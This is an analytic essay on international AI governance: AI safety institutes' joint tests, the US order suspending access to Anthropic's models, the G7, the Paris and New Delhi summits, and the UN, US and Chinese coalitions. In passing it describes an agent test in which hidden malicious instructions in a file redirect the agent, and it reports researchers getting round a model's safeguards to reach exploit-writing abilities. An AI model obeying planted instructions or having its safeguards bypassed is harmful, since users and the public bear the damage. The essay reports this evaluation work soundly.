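The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described the pilot as a way to compare methods. Teams from the three leading institutes ran the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same school mathematics problems. Singapore's team first measured its accuracy at 89.9 per cent, while the American team got 96.4 per cent, although both teams had given the model the same worked examples.

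The teams shared their code and records, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the model's answers and how much text it let the model produce. After the correction, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2 per cent. On a reading test, the American score was nearly ten points above the British one, mainly because the Americans had put more work into their instructions to the model. Two regulators who agreed on what is safe could therefore reach different verdicts on the same model. Discovering these differences is useful, especially for governments that hope to rely on one another's tests.

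None of it was secret, though. Anyone could download the model and the tests, and the members acknowledged that two of the three tests were probably too easy to tell strong models apart. A Chinese laboratory could have taken part without learning much that it couldn't find online. The work did benefit from a small group of specialists who met every week, which is a reason to keep a technical project small but not to limit it to allies.

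In the more ambitious July 2025 exercise, participants tested agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks in which a user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and others in which a harmless request led the agent to a file containing hidden malicious instructions. The tools were simulated, so the agents could not cause real damage. Kenya has no frontier developer, but it wrote ten of the fraud tasks and worked on the Kiswahili version. The exercise covered nine languages, including Mandarin Chinese and Farsi, although no Chinese or Iranian institution took part.

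The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the agents handled about 40 per cent of the English tasks acceptably. The best result for any combination of model and risk was roughly 60 to 70 per cent, compared with about 99 per cent in an earlier test of ordinary conversation. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task, so these figures don't measure danger alone. The participants also tried two AI models as judges, which disagreed with human markers in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases and were more lenient for most languages.

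Teams from Britain, Australia and the EU tested the cybersecurity skills of two open models on public sets of hacking problems. Faults in the test environment affected between 13 and 40 per cent of the tasks that the models failed, so the scores may understate what the models could do, which matters if a government uses such scores to decide whether a model is safe to release. But the report conceals the names of all the models, so even here readers learn about methods but not about the dangers of a particular product.

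Members may well share more in confidence without outsiders knowing. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, which is closer to the kind of sharing that would support the case for allied forums. But those two governments have shared intelligence for decades, so their cooperation is weak evidence of how a group of ten would cooperate.

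According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian institute has since argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods, but should withhold test material on weapons and cyberattacks and details of how to get past a model's safeguards. A trusted group could usefully share this withheld material among its members. The network's published work shows that allies can standardise their tests, but not how often they share this more sensitive material.

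### The network loses "safety" from its name

Every member except the United States took part in the second and third exercises. The change of government may be the reason, since the account of the second exercise was published three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, but neither exercise's account explains the absence.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the network's purpose was to build trust in AI, and his department linked that trust to wider adoption.

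Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the reconstituted American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has a mandate centred on national security. Dropping the word from the network's name probably made it easier for American officials to stay involved.

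They did stay, and the American standards agency NIST later published the network's agreed practices for automated tests in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first full guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). It advises independent testers on choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping records.

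The network has therefore survived a large change in American policy, partly by concentrating on measurement, where its members still agree. At its launch it also planned to work on a common approach to assessing the risks of advanced systems, a subject on which governments are more likely to differ. A group whose members were chosen for their shared values can last after those values diverge, but it may have to narrow its work.

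### The American order of June 2026

The United States has far more computing power for AI than all its allies put together. The claim that allies hold enough of frontier AI to matter therefore depends mostly on the United States, and is true only while it cooperates.

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

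According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order came after another American company told officials that researchers had found a way round the models' safeguards. The method reportedly gave access to abilities such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic raised the fear that intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. Anthropic thought the weaknesses were minor and also present in other companies' models.

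One of the rules that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in specific countries, including China and Russia, but he required a licence for every foreign person worldwide. On its face, the order treated a British government tester the same as a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a requirement this broad, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) also called the order's breadth unprecedented.

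The order alarmed allied politicians. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that public figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands spoke of a "wake-up call" and described access to frontier models as critical infrastructure. Nolan (2026) writes in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the order confirmed some of Europe's worst fears about depending on American technology.

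On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. As far as the published terms show, a French engineer at an approved American power company could then use the model, but the French government could not. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models.

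The episode lasted less than three weeks, and its significance is easy to overstate. The security concern may have been real, American customers lost access as well, and a ban on all foreigners is harder to evade than a ban on a few countries. But Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued that such volatility undercuts global safety and governance. This is especially true of shared testing, because an allied institute can't plan to examine the most dangerous models if it might lose access to them overnight. RUSI adds that outside testers will need more access as models become more sophisticated.

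The United States may also have changed what it expects of an ally. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that shared values and security interests were no longer enough for the White House, which also wanted to know how a partner could help the United States win the AI race. A stable democracy now also needs something to offer, such as minerals, money or a place in the chip industry. Countries chosen for what they can offer may not agree about the dangers of AI.

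### The G7 at Évian

The G7 leaders met in Évian three days after the order, and China was not invited. France had invited executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral AI to a working lunch with the leaders. The G7's Hiroshima code had set out how developers everywhere should behave, and at Évian governments also discussed which countries should be able to use American models.

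The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the G7 talks covered access for "trusted partners". The phrase referred to allied countries, but nine days later Lutnick used nearly the same words for American organisations in his exemption. The leaders also discussed supply chains and sharing information about AI incidents.

They reached firmer agreement on protecting children. In their declaration on it, they promised AI systems suited to the user's age, joint action against AI-generated child abuse material, and compatible rules across advanced economies. Few governments want to oppose such measures, so this agreement is little evidence of whether the same allies could accept limits on frontier models.

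Anthropic and Google DeepMind called at the summit for a US-led coalition to set international rules for AI, and Canada agreed. Both companies would benefit if such a coalition kept allied markets open to them, and Anthropic had just experienced the consequences of not having one. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but the companies were hardly neutral about who should write the rules.

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, answered on the summit's last day by inviting all countries to join the cooperation organisation Beijing was setting up. Quartz pointed out that Chinese models are often available at little or no cost and that users can download them in full, so a later ban could not take them away. This makes a promise of access to American models less valuable to a country outside the G7, or even to a nervous ally.

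### An alliance of democracies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed a coalition of democracies well before Évian. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, he argued that nothing about AI guarantees that it will favour democracy. Autocratic governments could use it for surveillance and propaganda, so he thought that democracies needed to have the upper hand when the most powerful systems arrived. He called his plan an "entente strategy", and it has three stages:

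- The democracies secure their supply chain, build up their AI quickly, and delay their adversaries by limiting access to chips and the machines that make them.
- They use their lead to gain military superiority, and they share AI's benefits with countries that support the coalition.
- As more countries accept the offer, the remaining adversaries become isolated, until they too do better by giving up the contest and taking the benefits.

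Besides a private meeting of allies, the plan includes a way to bring in rivals, much as Nordhaus's climate club does.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied that same month in *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that nobody yet knows how to control AI that surpasses humans across the board, so the first country to build it would lose control of the system rather than gain power over its rivals, and everyone would suffer the consequences. He therefore called the contest a suicide race and thought a coalition set on winning it would speed it up.

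As an alternative, Tegmark wanted the United States and China each to stop their own companies, out of self-interest, from building systems they could not control, while continuing to develop more limited AI tools for medicine, science and industry. The two governments could then press other countries to do the same. Neither country needs an alliance to restrain its own companies, and an alliance against China would make it harder for the two governments to press others together.

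Amodei's side can reasonably reply that a lead gives the democracies time to be cautious. If they are two years ahead, they can use one of those years to make a dangerous system safe, whereas countries that are level with each other would risk falling behind if they waited. For this to work, someone has to recognise when to slow down, and the leading companies, which compete with each other as well as with China, have to stop at the same time. The coalition would also have to give up some of the military advantage it was formed to gain.

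If the main threat is that an autocracy will use obedient AI against its own people or its neighbours, it matters a great deal who builds it first, and Tegmark's argument is weaker. If the main threat is instead that nobody can make the AI obey, a lead is useful only if the leader uses it to work on safety, and publicly seeking military superiority gives China a strong reason not to wait. One weakness of Tegmark's plan is that it relies on both governments seeing the danger in the same way and each believing that the other has stopped.

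The order of June 2026 exposed a more practical problem with the entente. Supporters join in return for access to AI, so they need to trust that the access will last. A government that had joined for this reason would have lost access for almost three weeks because of a decision in which it had no say. A written guarantee of access for members would help, but it would require the United States to accept limits on its own export controls, which it has shown little sign of wanting to do.

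Amodei returned to international cooperation in September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but it could not do the same for global cooperation, which needs governments.

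The new proposal is hard to combine with the 2024 plan. A coalition that depends on staying ahead loses some of its lead if its companies slow down and Chinese companies do not. Its members would then have to hold China back more effectively, most obviously with tighter chip controls, or persuade it to slow down too. They could attempt to hold China back among themselves, but they would have to talk to Beijing to persuade it to slow down.

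## When everyone is invited: Paris, New Delhi and the United Nations

France and India both drew far more countries to their AI summits than Britain had invited to Bletchley, and the United Nations convened all 193 of its members in Geneva. China signed the closing statements in both Paris and New Delhi, while the United States objected most loudly at both summits. People who prefer smaller forums expect large meetings to produce weak texts because they think a rival like China, rather than the United States, will refuse anything stronger.

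### Two refusals in Paris

Participants from more than 100 countries attended the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The closing statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. Some counts are slightly higher, such as the 61 countries and regional blocs in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, perhaps because a few governments signed late.

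The statement covers access to AI, innovation, jobs, energy use and international cooperation. It commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their part in progress on AI safety, and notes the voluntary commitments that companies made there. But the only risk it singles out for further work is the risk to "information integrity", roughly the reliability of what people read and see. It contains no proposals on thresholds for severe risks, although ministers in Seoul had hoped to bring some to this summit.

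On the day Britain refused to sign, Downing Street said that the text did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). Five months later, Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, wrote to another member of the House of Lords that the government agreed with much of the declaration but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security".

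These reasons did not convince everyone. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Britain did sign other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it wasn't boycotting the event.

A British government source cited by the business news site PYMNTS complained about specific wording that Britain could not amend. There was little time left for changes. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a note sent to EU governments on 7 February, presents the text as ready for adoption, with only "a minor update in the title".

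The United States declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS cites reports that American officials disliked the text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity. The text does call for global reflection on gender equality and linguistic diversity, among other subjects, and it reaffirms a commitment to start a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel on AI.

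Vice President J.D. Vance gave further clues in his speech to the summit, warning against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". The German broadcaster DW reports that he also warned governments that cheap technology from authoritarian states meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He left after speaking.

France could not easily have satisfied both Britain and the United States. A stronger passage on national security might have persuaded Britain to sign without putting off the United States, but clearer plans for global governance would probably have made an American signature even less likely. China caused no visible difficulty. Its vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, told the summit that China wanted to work with other countries on AI security.

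The refusals removed most of the statement's breadth, if we measure breadth by AI development. The hosts had included China, but without the United States, the signatories together had at most about a quarter of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers.

### Who signed in New Delhi

India held the next summit from 16 to 20 February 2026 and opened it to the public. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) puts attendance at 300,000 and calls the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". This time the United States, Britain and China all signed the declaration.

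Reports give different numbers of signatories, depending on the date and whether they count organisations. On 21 February India announced 88 signatories, which its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said were 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the next three days, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

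The list in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) dates from between these announcements. It includes Bangladesh but not yet the other two, and the two organisations it names are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The final total was therefore 89 countries and two organisations, so the figure of "more than 90 countries" in some articles is slightly too high.

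The embassy's list includes several pairs of enemies, such as Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. Of the 58 countries that had signed in Paris, 51 signed again. The seven that did not were Djibouti, Monaco, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican, and the African Union Commission is missing too. It's odd that Nigeria and South Africa did not sign at the first summit in the series held in a developing country, though they may have had reasons unrelated to the text.

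India wanted as many signatories as possible. On the Friday, according to the news site Common Dreams, Vaishnaw told reporters that there was "huge consensus" and that "we are just trying to maximize the number". He hoped for more than 80. A host with this aim has good reason to leave out anything that might deter a government from signing.

The declaration was due that day but came out late on Saturday, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Despite the delay, the final text is almost identical to a draft dated 10 February in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), apart from corrections to the English. That draft is marked "revised", so negotiators may have removed more ambitious passages earlier.

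China also signed despite apparently having little presence at the New Delhi summit. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* quotes a participant who found Chinese participation "almost nonexistent", because the summit overlapped with the Chinese New Year holiday. This is one person's impression, but if it is right, China signed without much of the contact between officials that is one of the main reasons to invite a rival.

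### How the safety wording changed

The table compares the New Delhi text with those from Paris and from the first day at Bletchley.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signatories** | 28 countries and the EU | 58 countries and two organisations | 89 countries and two organisations |
| **United States** | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| **China** | Signed | Signed | Signed |
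| **Gravest danger mentioned** | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Risks to information integrity | None; only "potential security aspects" of AI |
| **Response** | Shared research on risks; suitable tests; more expertise in government | More work on transparency; support for a UN dialogue and panel | Industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks" |

The words "safety", "risk" and "harm" do not appear in the New Delhi declaration. The Brussels Times reported that the signatories had called for "safe, trustworthy, and robust" AI, but the phrase in the text is "secure, trustworthy and robust". In this field, security usually means protection against attackers, while safety also covers accidents and systems that escape human control.

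In the table, the summits with longer guest lists have weaker language on safety, but with only three texts, several explanations fit. Britain chose frontier risks as the subject of its summit, France wanted to promote investment and public-interest uses of AI, and India wanted to spread the technology's benefits. The American government also changed between the first summit and the second. China signed all three texts, including the one that mentions catastrophic harm, so its presence can't explain why the phrase later disappeared.

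Participants still discussed severe risks outside the declaration. Yoshua Bengio presented the second International AI Safety Report in New Delhi, and researchers held sessions on testing. Officials from many more countries could hear the evidence, but none of them had to agree to act on it.

### Did the text win support by asking for little?

The day before India announced the signatories, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He said governance has to be local because it should serve the interests of particular people (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He accused the planned UN dialogue of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear" and argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

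The text contained very little that Kratsios had rejected, although Common Dreams had reasonably guessed from his speech that the United States would not sign it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, and nobody promised money, tests or reports. The signatories "take note" of seven products of the summit, including a charter on access to AI and principles for retraining workers. In diplomatic language, taking note of something means acknowledging that it exists without endorsing it.

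*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the New Delhi declaration has no mechanism for tracking even its voluntary commitments. The summits also have no permanent secretariat, so each host starts more or less afresh, and nobody is responsible for checking what became of the last host's promises. It would be hard to accuse a government of breaking its word if it did nothing about the declaration.

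The Paris and New Delhi texts differ more in their subjects than in their obligations. The Paris statement supports the UN dialogue, human rights, gender equality and the UN's development goals. The New Delhi text omits all of these and refers to respect for national sovereignty, which is close to what Kratsios asked for. Brookings suggests that Washington may be open to cooperation as long as it is voluntary and non-binding, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the United States refused the Paris statement, which was also non-binding.

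The United States was also trying to sell its AI systems abroad. In the same speech, Kratsios announced government loans, volunteers and other help for countries that buy them. It would have been awkward to offer the host partnership and refuse its declaration in the same week.

Britain's signature is harder to explain from what it had said in Paris. It had objected that the Paris statement did not sufficiently address national security, but the New Delhi declaration, which has two short paragraphs on security, addresses it no better. Britain may have changed its mind about what such texts are for, or it may have found signing easier once the Americans were willing. Its decision suggests that a government's stated reasons for refusing a text do not reliably predict what it would accept.

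So India probably had to ask for little in New Delhi to get agreement. It also had to avoid subjects that the United States disliked even as statements of principle. Getting the same 89 countries to accept a duty to test frontier models would be much harder, and the declaration is no evidence that a host could do it.

The text may still have some value. The Brussels Times reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his work on AI safety, told the news agency AFP that the commitments might not be "entirely substantial" but that it mattered that governments were making any. One product the signatories recognised, the Trusted AI Commons, is a shared collection of testing tools, benchmarks and advice, which could help countries that lack expertise more than another promise would.

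### Military AI: the same governments, a different text

A separate series of summits deals with the responsible use of AI in the military. At the first, which the Netherlands held in The Hague in February 2023, more than 60 governments, including the United States and China, supported a "call to action". Natorski quotes its preamble, which describes AI as "influencing and changing our world fundamentally", wording that no government would find difficult to accept.

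At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 of the more than 90 governments present supported a "blueprint for action", including the United States but not China. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 governments supported a set of principles, and both the United States and China declined.

Both powers therefore supported the first text, one supported the second, and neither supported the third. This looks like the trade-off between breadth and depth, since the later texts tried to be more practical than the first. But all three were non-binding, and American policy changed between the second and third summits, so the wording may not have been the main reason support fell.

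Comparing A Coruña with New Delhi avoids part of this difficulty. The A Coruña summit took place about two weeks before the New Delhi declaration, so the same leaders were in power in Washington and Beijing. Both governments refused A Coruña's non-binding text on military AI but signed New Delhi's non-binding text on sharing AI's benefits. A change of government can't explain the difference, which must come from the subject, the wording or the host. The subject probably mattered a great deal, because rivals have most reason to fear restraining themselves alone when it comes to their armed forces.

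The military summits also show that the number of signatories can be misleading. In A Coruña, 35 governments supported principles that the two leading AI powers would not, and those governments may well follow them. But their support does little to prevent an accident between American and Chinese forces. For that purpose, the vague text from The Hague at least had the support of both the United States and China, although it committed them to almost nothing.

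### Countries that do not build frontier AI

Most of the countries missing from AI forums are much poorer than China and have no frontier developer, though arguments about inclusion usually concern China. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states took part in none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives from outside the UN. New Delhi improved on this, but 104 UN members have not signed its declaration.

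Sumaya Nur Adan, in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, wrote shortly before Bletchley about whether developed countries should invite the rest. She first gives three reasons why they might prefer to meet by themselves:

- A small and similar group can reach agreement more quickly.
- Most of the risk comes from the few countries with leading AI companies, so agreement among those countries may be enough for now.
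- Rules that a small group writes can spread later. Many countries have copied the EU's data protection law, and more than 130 joined a plan for a minimum corporate tax that began in the OECD and the G20.

Adan accepts that these reasons have merit, but she thinks policymakers underrate the opposing case. She argues first that AI spreads. As the methods become cheaper and better known, many countries will be able to build what only a few can build today. Some dangerous tools have already reached this point. Biological design tools, which are AI systems that help scientists design molecules or organisms, need relatively little computing power, so a single country that failed to control their publication could endanger everyone.

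This applies the weakest-link argument to countries that are not considered AI powers. The argument is strong for tools of this kind but currently weaker for the largest frontier models, because very few countries have the resources to train one. Many countries would also need practical help along with the invitation, since attending a summit does not give a government the specialists it would need to recognise a dangerous biological tool.

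Her second argument is that countries are more likely to accept rules they helped to write. Early agreements can frame the problem in a way that is hard to change later. For instance, they may treat the spread of technology mainly as a danger when poorer countries see it as their route to development. Adan cites two failures by groups of rich countries, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment in the 1990s and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement about a decade later. She suggests both faltered because the countries left out mistrusted them.

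The two cases support her argument less well than they first appear to, because both agreements met decisive opposition from inside the negotiating group. France pulled out of the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting agreement in 2012. Mistrust among outsiders may have made the agreements less attractive, but they might have survived it if the negotiating members had been satisfied.

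Adan also argues that including poorer countries would make rival coalitions less likely, and that these countries have their own expertise. The claim about expertise has since gained some support, for example from Kenya's work on the AI safety institutes' joint test of agents. Countries where workers label training data, or where models must work in languages their developers do not speak, are likely to notice faults that an American laboratory would miss.

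Her last argument is ethical. A system released in one country can spread false information or take away jobs in any other, so the people affected should have a say in the rules. Unlike the others, this argument doesn't depend on inclusion producing better agreements. It could justify inviting a country even if its presence slowed the negotiations, although it doesn't establish how much delay a host should accept. Adan still sees a place for "tight-knit discussions" among developed countries or great powers.

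People can also be invited to a summit and have little influence on it. Hickok and colleagues draw this distinction, though most of their evidence concerns campaigners and academics. India gave such groups sessions on the main programme but kept them out on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and company executives. Hickok and colleagues write that the terms of inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted." The draft declaration was circulating among governments before the summit opened, so the crowds in New Delhi can have had hardly any effect on it.

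Poorer countries also bring different ideas of what counts as a risk. Okolo and Raji describe the African Union's 2024 AI strategy, which groups risks into four categories. Environmental risks include electronic waste and the strain that data centres put on water supplies. System-level risks include bias, discrimination and failures of data protection. Structural risks include unemployment and unequal access to AI. The fourth category covers threats to African values, such as the loss of indigenous knowledge. A forum that addressed all of these risks would have less time for the dangers that filled the agenda at Bletchley.

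That would be a real drawback if the forum were the only place to discuss those dangers. It would matter less if a smaller body dealt with frontier models and the larger one with how countries use AI. But the countries in the larger body would then have to accept that a few others were deciding how to control the most powerful systems, and several of Adan's arguments are reasons to refuse.

### The first UN dialogue

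The UN is the only forum where every state has a seat by right. Its members agreed in 2024 to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia chaired it, and companies, academics and campaigners attended alongside governments. The four themes were AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight.

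During the consultations before the session, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This ranking does not prove that a universal body will never concentrate on safety, though supporters of small forums could read it that way. Governments can put capacity-building first without opposing safety measures, and transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly. The people and organisations that send submissions to the UN are also not a representative sample, and those most worried about AI may be the most likely to write.

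Many governments also have more basic problems than frontier models. According to Okolo and Raji, 37 per cent of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67 per cent worldwide. If the UN weighted its members by how much advanced AI they build, the ranking might change, but it would no longer be a forum of equals.

Capacity-building and safety overlap. A government needs trained staff to test a system, investigate an accident or notice that someone is misusing a biological tool. Money for internet connections and data centres does much less for safety, and could even increase the number of places where someone can build dangerous systems. Whether capacity-building, the governments' first choice, also helps with safety, the other groups' first choice, therefore depends on what the money pays for.

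The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called at the session for a global system of AI governance. Tanner and colleagues report that he also proposed a pledge on child safety, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. In a speech in Paris the year before, published by the United Nations, he had warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". The American representative spoke instead about adoption, economic growth and liberty, and the EU representative warned of a race to the bottom, with little sign that the three were negotiating over the same issues.

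Chinese institutions tend to favour the UN as the centre of AI governance. The World Internet Conference recommended a UN-centred system in a 2025 report, where it also blamed differences in countries' development and priorities for obstructing cooperation. Those differences would be greatest inside the UN. The preference still makes sense for Beijing, because many UN members share its emphasis on development and the American lead in AI doesn't give Washington extra votes.

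### A scientific panel appointed by vote

The dialogue's companion body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The United States was much more isolated in this vote than China has been at any of the AI summits.

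The General Assembly decides by majority, so the panel went ahead despite the American objection, which would have stopped it under a consensus rule. Outvoting the leading AI power worked because the panel needs only scientists, a budget and access to published research, none of which the United States could easily withhold. A majority vote could not have made American companies delay releasing a model.

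The panel draws its members from all five of the UN's regional groups. Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The co-chairs declined to recommend any policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence, and the report makes no policy recommendations either.

Their first report, which they presented in Geneva, covered more than the needs of developing countries. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lagged behind. The panel warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. It also traced the gap between countries to who can influence AI's development as well as who can use it, which is close to Adan's argument.

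Universal membership therefore did not keep severe risks out of the panel's work, although it may have kept them from the top of the governments' list. The scientists could probably include these risks because they did not need each government's consent to their findings. The International AI Safety Report benefited from the same freedom. Broad forums seem better at producing shared evidence than commitments, because a government can tolerate a finding it dislikes.

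Having two reports with overlapping subjects and the same chair is somewhat wasteful. But the UN panel can claim a connection with the many states that nominated no experts for the older report. The duplication may be justified if this makes ministers in those states more willing to believe the panel's warnings, but it is too early to tell.

Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a private discussion in late July were cautiously positive about Geneva. Several saw it as the first real opportunity for developing countries to shape the direction of global AI governance. Others found the debate abstract and doubted that the UN would achieve much of substance unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models. The panel has a three-year term in which to build a reputation, but the dialogue has a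 mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

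## Rival coalitions: Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

In the summer of 2026, the United States and China each enlarged its own coalition. Ten new partners joined Pax Silica, the American initiative on technology supply chains, at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June. On 16 July, 29 countries signed the agreement founding China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. The UN held its universal dialogue in Geneva between the two events.

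Critics of exclusive forums warn that a state left out of one will build its own. The new group might write competing standards or give its members a reason to ignore the original forum's rules, and that forum could lose more from this than it gained by excluding the state. The argument holds only if exclusion led the state to organise a rival group and that group makes AI harder to govern. China might have built the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) even if it had not been excluded, and WAICO might do little harm.

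### Pax Silica

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched Pax Silica in December 2025. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its nonbinding founding declaration. The initiative covers supplies of semiconductors, rare earths and other materials and products that AI depends on. VOA reports that the State Department wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure other countries.

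China is the most obvious supplier of this kind. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* notes that Beijing has tightened its export controls on rare earths, which advanced industries need. Pax Silica is therefore partly a response to Chinese restrictions, just as China's drive to make its own chips is partly a response to American ones.

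A club is well suited to securing mineral supplies. If Japan finds a second source of a mineral, its supply is safer whether or not China has signed an agreement.

Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and the EU joined at the June summit, bringing the total to 24 signatories. Tanner and colleagues also describe several looser ways of taking part. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement, and more than a dozen affiliate countries attended. The United States and 34 other countries signed a statement at the summit favouring economic growth through AI.

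On 1 July the State Department also invited applications for three Pax Silica projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each, using funds that Congress had originally provided for semiconductor security. The money would pay for a system that checks where chips, minerals and AI equipment come from and speeds trusted shipments through customs. Panama would test it first at its ports, and other Pax Silica members would follow if it worked. A club can reserve faster customs clearance for its members, which gives outsiders a practical reason to join.

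### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the State Department announced a second, more specific text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The United States signed it with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technology, including software, materials and knowledge, that would give hostile actors "a meaningful military or intelligence advantage" if they stole it. They also agreed to protect the infrastructure that AI supply chains rely on, such as ports, power supplies and computer networks. They plan to set up working groups, one of which will create economic hubs to attract investment in AI.

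None of the ten partners that had joined in June were among the first signatories. This fits the trade-off between breadth and depth, since the new text asks for more than the original declaration did. But the reason may only be scheduling. Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign within the week, and if they did, European governments were slower to sign rather than less willing.

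### From a Chinese initiative to an organisation

In October 2023, President Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles with no members or staff. Guey and colleagues find that the initiative and the plans that followed emphasise openness, equality, sovereignty and development.

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025, at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, and published a 13-point action plan alongside it. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) presents the organisation as a way to make AI governance more "open, inclusive and equitable". Xi Jinping promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders in South Korea that autumn, and President Vladimir Putin backed it in February 2026, according to the Russian news agency Interfax.

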